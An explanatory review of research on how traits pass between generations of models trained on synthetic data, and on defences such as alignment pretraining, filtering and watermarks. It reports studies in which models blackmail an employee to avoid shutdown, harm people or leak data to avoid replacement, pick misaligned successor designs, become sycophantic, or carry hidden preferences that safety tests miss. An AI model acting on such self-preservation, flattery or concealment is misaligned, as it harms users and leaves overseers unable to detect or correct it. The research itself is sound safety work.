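In most experiments, a trait that researchers plant in a model fades or holds steady when later models train on its output. Traits tend to grow when the same influence acts in every generation, such as a bias the models already had or a person who keeps choosing the same kind of answer. Cognitive scientists studied a version of this question long before chatbots, because people also learn language from others who learned it the same way.

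### A chain of learners returns to its prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain in which each learner hears the previous one speak, infers the language, and speaks it to the next. The learners all use Bayes's rule and start from the same prior. Suppose each picks a language at random, in proportion to how probable it seems given what they heard. As the chain gets longer, the chance that the latest learner speaks a given language then approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the first learner spoke.

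Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and the prior probability of A is 0.7. Each speaker utters a single signal, which matches their own language 80% of the time. By Bayes's rule:

- P(A | signal for A) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.903
- P(A | signal for B) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.368

The chance that the next learner speaks A is therefore:

- after a speaker of A: 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 ≈ 0.796
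- after a speaker of B: 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 0.475

In the long run, the share of A, x, must stay the same from one generation to the next, so x = 0.796x + 0.475(1 − x), which gives x = 0.7, the same as the prior. If the first learner speaks B, the chance of A quickly approaches this value, reaching 48%, 63% and 68% over the next three generations. This happens because the prior affects every learner's decision, while the first learner's language enters the chain only once.

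Giving each learner more evidence slows the convergence to the prior but doesn't prevent it. With ten signals per learner, the distance from the prior halves about every 12 generations. With 100 signals, halving it would take billions of generations. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how soon a trait will fade, and a trait that shows clearly in a large training set could outlast any real lineage.

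The prediction holds for people. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which participants learned a mathematical function from the responses of earlier participants. Over successive participants, the responses settled on functions that reflected the learners' own biases.

### Learners that pick the likeliest answer

If each learner always chooses the most probable language rather than choosing at random, the outcome instead depends on how much evidence passes between generations and how reliable that evidence is.

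| Evidence per learner | Long-run share of A, choosing at random | Long-run share of A, choosing the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| one signal, 60% reliable | 70% | 100% |
| one signal, 80% reliable | 70% | 50% |
| two signals, 80% reliable | 70% | 90% |

A 60% signal is too weak to overcome the prior, so every learner chooses A. An 80% signal always overcomes it, so learners copy what they hear, and mistakes in the two directions balance out. With two 80% signals, a learner chooses B only if both point to B, because the prior decides when they disagree. Any prior for A from just above 50% to about 94% then leads to 90% of learners choosing A in the long run, so a slight preference can become a very strong one.

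Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can be understood as a search for the most likely hypothesis. Developers also tend to sample text at settings that favour probable outputs. Both are reasons to expect chains of language models to exaggerate their leanings at least some of the time.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

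*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the theory to language models to reveal their priors. But it cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so a chain of them may end in model collapse instead of settling at the prior.

The theory also assumes that every learner has the same prior and gets evidence only from the learner before it. But developers change their models' designs, use several generators and keep adding human text. If half the signals in the two-language chain came from people who all spoke B, the long-run share of A would fall from 70% to about 57%.

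The prior depends on where training starts. When developers fine-tune a finished model, the prior is that model's existing tendencies. A network with random weights has no learned tendencies about owls or politics, so in pretraining the prior comes mostly from the rest of the data mix. The theory therefore predicts that a chain of fine-tuned copies will drift back towards the original model, while a chain of newly pretrained models will drift towards whatever their other data favours.

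### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen and Llama models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They planted seven traits: misalignment, sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and a mystical, gushing tone they call "bliss".

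In each cycle, the current model wrote new examples and the researchers trained the next model on them. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model that had it.

Their simplest method was ordinary fine-tuning on answers to requests for advice, restarting from the original model in every cycle. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some longer runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. This fits the two-language chain, where the prior has less influence when each generation gets more evidence.

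Traits grew only in a few runs with very little data, and small changes stopped the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. They repeated the 24-example run ten times with the same first model and different random seeds, and the trait didn't grow in any of the repeats. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats. When they retrained the first model too, none of the repeats reproduced the original growth.

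They also trained base models on free-form documents, which is closer to pretraining. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In Qwen3-32B, for example, misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

When a trait did grow under either method, the model's writing usually got much worse. One model scored nearly the maximum for superstitious optimism by answering mostly in lucky emojis. A developer would notice such a model at once, so this kind of growth is unlikely to spread far by accident.

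The experiments used only 12 test questions per trait and at most a few thousand training examples, so they are only suggestive about pretraining. The most relevant result is still that traits held steady at larger sample sizes, because pretraining uses far more data.

### An owl preference over ten generations

The traits in those experiments were visible in the training text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the owl-and-numbers test of subliminal learning to ten generations in three separate lineages. Each lineage began with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 90 examples expressing a preference for owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained on filtered number lists that its predecessor had generated.

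They tracked the owl preference by recording how often a model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal, and by using a probe to measure how far its internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction of an owl-preferring teacher's. To avoid circularity, they built the probe for each lineage from the teachers of the other two.

| | First teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
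|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe reading, relative to the teacher's | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers, so the 21.1% rate in generation ten is well above chance. Most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation kept about 86% of the previous one's owl mentions up to generation five, and about 93% from then on. At the later rate, about 10% of answers would still mention owls in generation 20. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would vanish or level off.

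The models could also carry the preference without showing it. All the training used Qwen's standard system prompt. With a blank system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, yet the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. Steering vectors made from the difference between each tenth-generation model and the original caused the original to mention owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with a blank system prompt.

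A safety test could therefore miss an inherited trait entirely if its questions come in the wrong context. The probe would not solve this problem in practice, because building it required the original teachers, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have. Nobody has tested whether a model that does not show the preference in any context could still pass it on.

These three lineages were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers identically except for the random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their teachers' lists passed so often. In another lineage, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, which left little data for its student, and the preference died out.

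Every generation also started from the same original weights and used low-rank fine-tuning, both of which make subliminal learning easier. Such a trait would probably fade faster if a company replaced its base model between generations, though nobody has run that experiment either.

### Rewarding the same thing every round

Roe and colleagues found that traits grew much more reliably with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. They also carried the trained weights forward from each cycle to the next instead of starting again.

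Superstitious optimism and bliss now grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. The answers remained fairly coherent, although the sentences became very short. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, but in these runs the reference was the model from the previous cycle. The penalty could therefore limit how far the model moved in each cycle, but not how far it moved over all of them. When the researchers restarted every cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

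This setup assumes that users always prefer the newest model's answers, which exaggerates the pressure in real feedback. But even a mild preference can add up if users express it in every round.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this kind of selection. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that shows a user four pictures and lets them enlarge a favourite. A public dataset then collected the enlarged pictures, which other developers could use for training. In the mathematical version, a chooser sees K outputs and picks output x with probability:

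e^r(x) / Σ e^r(xⱼ)

Here r(x), the reward, measures how much the chooser likes x. If K is large, a model trained only on the chosen outputs will produce x with probability:

p(t + 1, x) = p(t, x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under the current model)

Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a well-liked output. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start. Selection alone therefore has the same effect as training the model to seek rewards.

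Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that people shown one flattering and one frank answer choose the flattering one 60% of the time. If p is the flattering share and people always choose between two answers, the next share is:

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both answers flatter, and the second covers mixed pairs. The flattering share reaches 43% after ten rounds and 85% after twenty. Human text slows the drift and can stop it early. If half of each training set is human text in which 10% of the answers flatter, the share levels off at about 12%, compared with about 55% if only a tenth is human text.

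Ferbach and colleagues also tested selection on an image model trained on ten kinds of picture. When they favoured pictures of aeroplanes, the model eventually generated almost nothing else. They then favoured the pictures an image classifier was most confident about, regardless of subject. Some subjects still crowded out others because the classifier recognised them more confidently. The mix of subjects stayed nearly even when real photographs made up two thirds of the training data.

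Selecting for quality could favour certain opinions or styles in the same way, if the judge is slightly more likely to approve them. Developers who filter synthetic text with another model should expect some of this bias, although the image experiment cannot show how strong it is for language.

### When several people choose

In practice, a company chooses which outputs to train on, and the public chooses which ones to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, studied what survives when both keep choosing indefinitely and the original human data shrinks to a negligible share. They found three outcomes:

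- If the company and the public have the same favourites, the model converges on those and loses everything else.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the company's survive, and the public's taste decides only which of those remain.

They also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, no system of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting model.

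The company's advantage in the third case looks fragile because it seems to come from a simplification in which only the company's choice directly determines the next model. With large pools of outputs, each side's choice multiplies an output's odds by a factor that depends on that side's reward for it. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so if both choices fully shaped every new model, the outputs with the highest combined reward would survive, whoever chose first.

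*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) also models users whose tastes shift as they see more of a model's output, so both the model and its users' preferences can drift. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that attackers could still steer the model through the outputs they selected, even after a limited amount of real data was added.

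### Political and social biases

A bias already in the original model differs from a planted trait because the prior supports it in every generation. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model then wrote continuations of the articles for the next generation to train on.

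A classifier labelled 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after fine-tuning on the balanced articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation of synthetic training. The models always generated text with the same deterministic method, which probably contributed to the rise because a small difference in probability could decide the wording every time. Similarly, a slight prior decides every split for learners who pick the most likely language.

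Wang and colleagues argue that the growing slant and the falling quality of the text had separate causes, because mostly different neurons tracked each one, but this evidence is only correlational. The classifier was accurate on articles written by people but may have been less reliable on the repetitive text that later generations of GPT-2 wrote.

A model's initial political slant can grow, shrink or reverse over generations, depending on the political leaning of the human posts in the training data. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found this in chains of 20 generations that more closely resemble the web. At each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model, drawn at random from four small models by different developers, on a pool to which they kept adding synthetic and new human posts. New human data and changing base models therefore seem able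 to outweigh any one model's prior.

They also found that human data from one kind of site had little influence on what models wrote for another. Political posts could therefore drift while encyclopedia articles stayed the same, even if the same models trained on both.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studied gender bias with Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 28,000 short biographies from 28 professions. The model read the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, then trained on the result. The researchers measured how much the model's ability to identify a person's profession differed between men and women.

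| | After human data | After 1 synthetic round | After 5 rounds, weights carried forward | After 5 rounds, restarting each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap score | 13.2 | 15.8 (17.5 when restarting) | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| General knowledge test | 42.1% | 42.0% (42.2% when restarting) | 32.1% | 39.1% |

The gap widened in the first round, before general knowledge declined, which supports the authors' claim that bias can grow unnoticed. It mostly followed existing stereotypes, with the model getting relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. When each round restarted from the same model, the gap jumped once and then fluctuated with no steady trend.

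Later rounds are harder to interpret because the model's score on a general knowledge test fell ten points as the gap grew. Proskurina and colleagues also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the model seemed healthy, but they measured it on each round's own training text. It may have fallen only because the synthetic biographies became more predictable. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked in the second round and had nearly returned to its starting point by the fifth. By then, the model did no better than guessing on the general knowledge test.

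### When to expect each outcome

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they planted or measured different kinds of trait under different kinds of training.

| Situation | Likely outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trait goes against the next model's prior, and models only imitate earlier output | fades, often slowly | theory and many small fine-tuning runs |
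| The same, with a large sample of text that clearly shows the trait | persists for many generations | one group's runs, up to 20 cycles |
| The original model already leans that way, and sampling favours likely outputs | grows, then levels off or breaks down with the model | a few studies of very small models |
| People or models reward the trait in every round, and the weights carry forward | grows, sometimes to an extreme | theory and one set of DPO experiments |
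| New human text enters in every generation | settles between the human data and the models' own leanings | theory and small fine-tuning runs |

In pretraining, an odd preference found in only one generator should fade, because the next models will probably learn from different generators. Traits that most chatbots share, such as politeness and cautious wording, are much more likely to persist, since users and graders often reward them and developers reinforce them in post-training.

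When a developer builds successive versions of a product on the same base model, the conditions are closer to those in which traits grew, especially if the developer keeps training the same weights on user feedback. Sycophancy is the most plausible trait to grow this way, since users may reward it without noticing. No published experiment has followed any trait through several generations of models pretrained from scratch, so these expectations for pretraining rest on theory and much smaller fine-tuning runs.

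## Can developers control what is passed on?

Developers can pass on behaviour they want by training a model on text that describes or displays it. In experiments, this can change behaviour a lot, but later training often weakens the effect. Keeping unwanted traits out is harder because no single defence reliably stops both traits that are visible in the training text and traits that aren't.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

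Web text includes many stories about machines that deceive or rebel, and a model may learn from them how an AI is expected to act. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens. The data for two of the models included about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well or badly.

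They then gave the models short scenarios with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. In the tests after post-training, they also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
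|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Web text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 21% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |

The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so the model might simply have learned the answers. But the good stories still reduced the rate from 40% to 6% before post-training on questions for which Tice and colleagues wrote no documents. Models trained on these stories scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on tests of general ability.

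Two results make the benefit less clear. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily once the model represents it clearly. And OLMo 2, an open model of similar size with its own post-training, chose the misaligned option only 8% of the time, so good post-training might achieve as much as the synthetic documents did. Tice and colleagues also did no reinforcement learning, and their test, picking one of two options, is much simpler than acting as an agent.

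### Explaining harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful web pages to explain the context and the danger. The language model turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

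After pretraining, every model went through safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, so the researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
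| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The full method also tags harmful passages during pretraining so developers can later steer the model away from similar text. The full method reduced the rate to 8.4%.

When Maini and colleagues deleted harmful pages from the training data, the model became less safe, probably because it had never seen such material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues found that filtering helped, but they removed discussion of AI rather than harmful content in general. Right after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared only after fine-tuning on mathematics, so a developer who tested the models earlier would have missed them.

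### Early or late in pretraining?

Tice and colleagues found that developers can add the documents late in training. When the documents appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 15% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 13% when they appeared throughout. Adding them late required about a tenth as much synthetic text.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens each, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. A generator wrote each comment to reflect a constitution, a written statement of the values the model should have. The comments made up about half a percent of the training mix.

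Comments added only at the end of pretraining made the model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, but its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas improved only when comments were added from the start. On those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for the larger model. This advantage shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character in the comments.

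The two studies used different kinds of text and different tests. Tice and colleagues' documents describe choices much like those in their test questions, so adding them late in training may be enough to teach a model the expected answers. Broader values may need longer exposure.

### What the laboratories report

According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has trained all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5 on synthetic documents that discuss its constitution for Claude and on stories about AI characters who follow it. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. In an experiment, training on a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

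The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning. However, Kutasov and colleagues tested this with tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which is an easier test than training that rewards only success at coding or mathematics.

Fine-tuning worked better when the training conversations included the assistant's reasons as well as its actions. Conversations in which the assistant only avoided unethical acts reduced misaligned behaviour on three similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

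The documents a model is trained on can determine what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, in different ways. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

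Li and colleagues applied the same method to AI agents that could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of such behaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. For the second model, the gap between the two approaches closed when they used much more fine-tuning data.

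In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI got much weaker results with a model similar to its o4-mini. It trained the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it reasoning training but no safety training. Good and bad stories still led to different answers on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. On agent tasks, neither set of stories changed the average score significantly.

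*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that the effect of training a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on constitutional documents partly survived later training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model blackmailed in 31.5% of trials, compared with 37% for a model trained without the documents. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. With 400 trials per model, the first gap could be chance, but the second is too large for that.

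A small amount of contrary data can undo the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 cases in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those cases with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it.

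These results are consistent if synthetic documents mainly influence how a model interprets its later training. Anthropic followed the documents with examples that agreed with them, while OpenAI followed them with training unrelated to values. Ordinary post-training data comes from many sources, and may well contain 2% conflicting examples, which was enough to reverse the model's behaviour in the shipping experiment.

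### Teaching a model when not to answer

Pleias built a much narrower habit into SYNTH, its fully synthetic dataset. According to *It's All Training*, 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply. The pipeline writes questions from passages that usually contain the answer, so without these cases the student would learn to always answer confidently. The written reasoning also includes symbols that show how certain each step is.

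Pleias's largest model did decline unfamiliar questions far more often than a comparable web-trained model. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the caution came from the 20%. Developers could measure that by pretraining the same model with several different shares of such questions.

### Changing the text to keep traits out

Filtering by content removes traits that a reader or classifier can recognise, such as insults, slogans or refusals that cite another company's policy. It fails when a trait is carried by small statistical patterns in the text, as in the paraphrases that Gisler and colleagues tested. Filtering can also remove material a model needs, as the safety experiment showed.

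Choosing a generator from another model family makes hidden transfer much weaker and less reliable, though it doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't stop the new model from learning tone, refusals or opinions that appear openly in the text. Developers may misjudge which models are related, because many products are built on another company's published weights.

Mixing several generators dilutes the quirks of each one. If ten generators each write a tenth of the synthetic text, a preference found in only one affects at most a tenth of the text. Dilution weakened the signal in experiments with number lists, but it doesn't weaken tendencies that all the generators share. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a related method, consensus decoding, for cases where only a minority of several datasets carry a hidden trait. The method can keep the trait from showing in the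 answers, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning the trait from an affected dataset.

A developer could instead have a carefully audited model rephrase human documents. Checking one generator is easier than checking a trillion tokens, and the human sources supply most of the content. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly, but they did not try it. The main weakness is that an audit can miss a preference the model shows only with certain prompts.

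Rewording only part of the data may not be enough to keep a trait from passing to the student. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, paraphrased the prompts in a biased teacher's dataset, and the trait still passed in many cases. But they left the teacher's answers unchanged, so the result is little evidence about whether having an audited model rewrite everything would work.

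Pages that a crawler collected before ChatGPT's release contain almost no chatbot text. Keeping them in the training data limits collapse and moves inherited traits back towards human tendencies. The supply of these pages is fixed, so their share shrinks as training sets grow, and the facts in them go out of date. Old human text is not neutral either. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, ordinary discussion of AI, much of it written by people, made models more likely to choose misaligned actions.

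### Changing how the student trains

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model early in fine-tuning:

loss = imitation loss + λ(t) × D(original, student)

D measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data and then falls steadily to zero. This makes the student less likely to pick up the teacher's preference at the start, while still letting it learn the task later.

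They fine-tuned five models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics solutions written by teacher models that had a favourite animal. Normal fine-tuning raised the probability of naming that animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 0.9. Mathematics scores rose by almost the same amount, 23 points without the penalty and 22 with it. Applying the penalty late worked less well. The method would be of little use at the start of pretraining, because a network with random weights has no useful behaviour to stay close to.

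Other methods require the developer to know the trait in advance. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples telling the student to show the trait, so that it is less likely to show the trait when the instruction is absent. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) limit how far the student's internal activity can move in the direction associated with a known trait. Developers can also train for more passes on fewer examples, which doesn't require knowing the trait. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) report that this reduced the transfer of an animal preference without losing the gain in mathematics.

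### Records and tests

If developers record which model wrote each document, they can find the affected text when someone later discovers a fault in that model. The K2 team filtered text by source model when it removed the outputs of Qwen and Llama models from NVIDIA's datasets. A useful record would also include the model's version, the prompt and the source document. Gisler and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of synthetic text, though they did not test this.

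Records do not reveal hidden traits, and crawled pages normally have no such records. Removing text from the training data does not change a model that has already trained on it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or try to correct its behaviour.

Testing the student can reveal a trait regardless of how it got there, but the test needs the right questions in the right context. The two versions of the shipping model gave similar answers in conversation but made opposite choices in their work tasks. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that some preferences grew and then faded during training, so checking only the final model can miss them. Cloud and colleagues recommend more rigorous safety tests that include monitoring a model's internal mechanisms, according to Nature Asia.

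### Watermarks as evidence of training

A watermark is a harmless statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds to a generator's output. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a "green" half and a "red" half at each position, and the generator slightly favours green tokens. Watermarked text might be 70% green, compared with about 50% for ordinary text.

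A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up some of this bias. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens in the student's own output and calculate:

z = (g − 0.5) × √n / 0.5

Here g is the share of tokens that are green, and n is the number of tokens. If 51% of 40,000 tokens are green, z is 4, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so the tester has to count each repeated phrase only once. In 2024, Sander and colleagues detected such traces in a fine-tuned model when only 5% of its training text carried the watermark.

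Pretraining makes detection harder because other text dilutes the signal. If the excess of green tokens were a tenth as large, the tester would need 100 times as many tokens, or 4 million, for the same confidence. Code and mathematics carry a weaker watermark than prose because they leave less choice of wording. Rephrasing the text with another model can remove most of the watermark. The method works only if the generator's developer added a watermark.

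A positive result shows that the student was probably trained on watermarked text. It cannot show whether the student's developer requested that text or collected it from the web, or whether the student acquired any other trait from the generator.

### Who should choose the values?

Anthropic chooses what its models pass on to later ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so earlier models have helped write the values that later ones train on.

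*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for writing and regularly revising such a document, drawing on political theory and citizen science. It presents the process as a starting point for discussion among scientists, regulators and citizens.

The case for leaving the choice to a company is that it is responsible for the product and can revise the document quickly when tests reveal a problem. But synthetic data can carry a generator's values into other companies' models, and so to people who never chose the original product and have no say as its customers. This strengthens the case for wider participation.

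Public participation would still leave open whose views should count. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses synthetic documents to make models more compassionate towards animals. Livestock farmers and animal-rights campaigners might define that compassion very differently. A public process in one country could also choose values that users elsewhere reject.

Web text also influences a model's behaviour, so developers can't avoid choosing which values to teach by leaving values out of pretraining. Tice and colleagues say that which values to teach is an open problem, and that people with bad intentions could use the same methods. In the cheese experiment, nobody could have predicted the second model's political positions from its fine-tuning data alone. To predict such positions, outsiders would also need to see the earlier documents.

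### What the law requires

Current disclosure rules would not give them that access. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, developers state whether they generated synthetic data for training and which models on the market they used to generate it. They do not have to include the prompts or the documents themselves.

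The template lists published datasets separately, even those that a model wrote, so readers may have to find a dataset's own documentation to learn which model wrote it.

California's training-data law lets developers decide whether to explain why they used synthetic data. Neither the Commission's template nor the California law requires developers to record which model wrote each document or to test the finished model for inherited traits.
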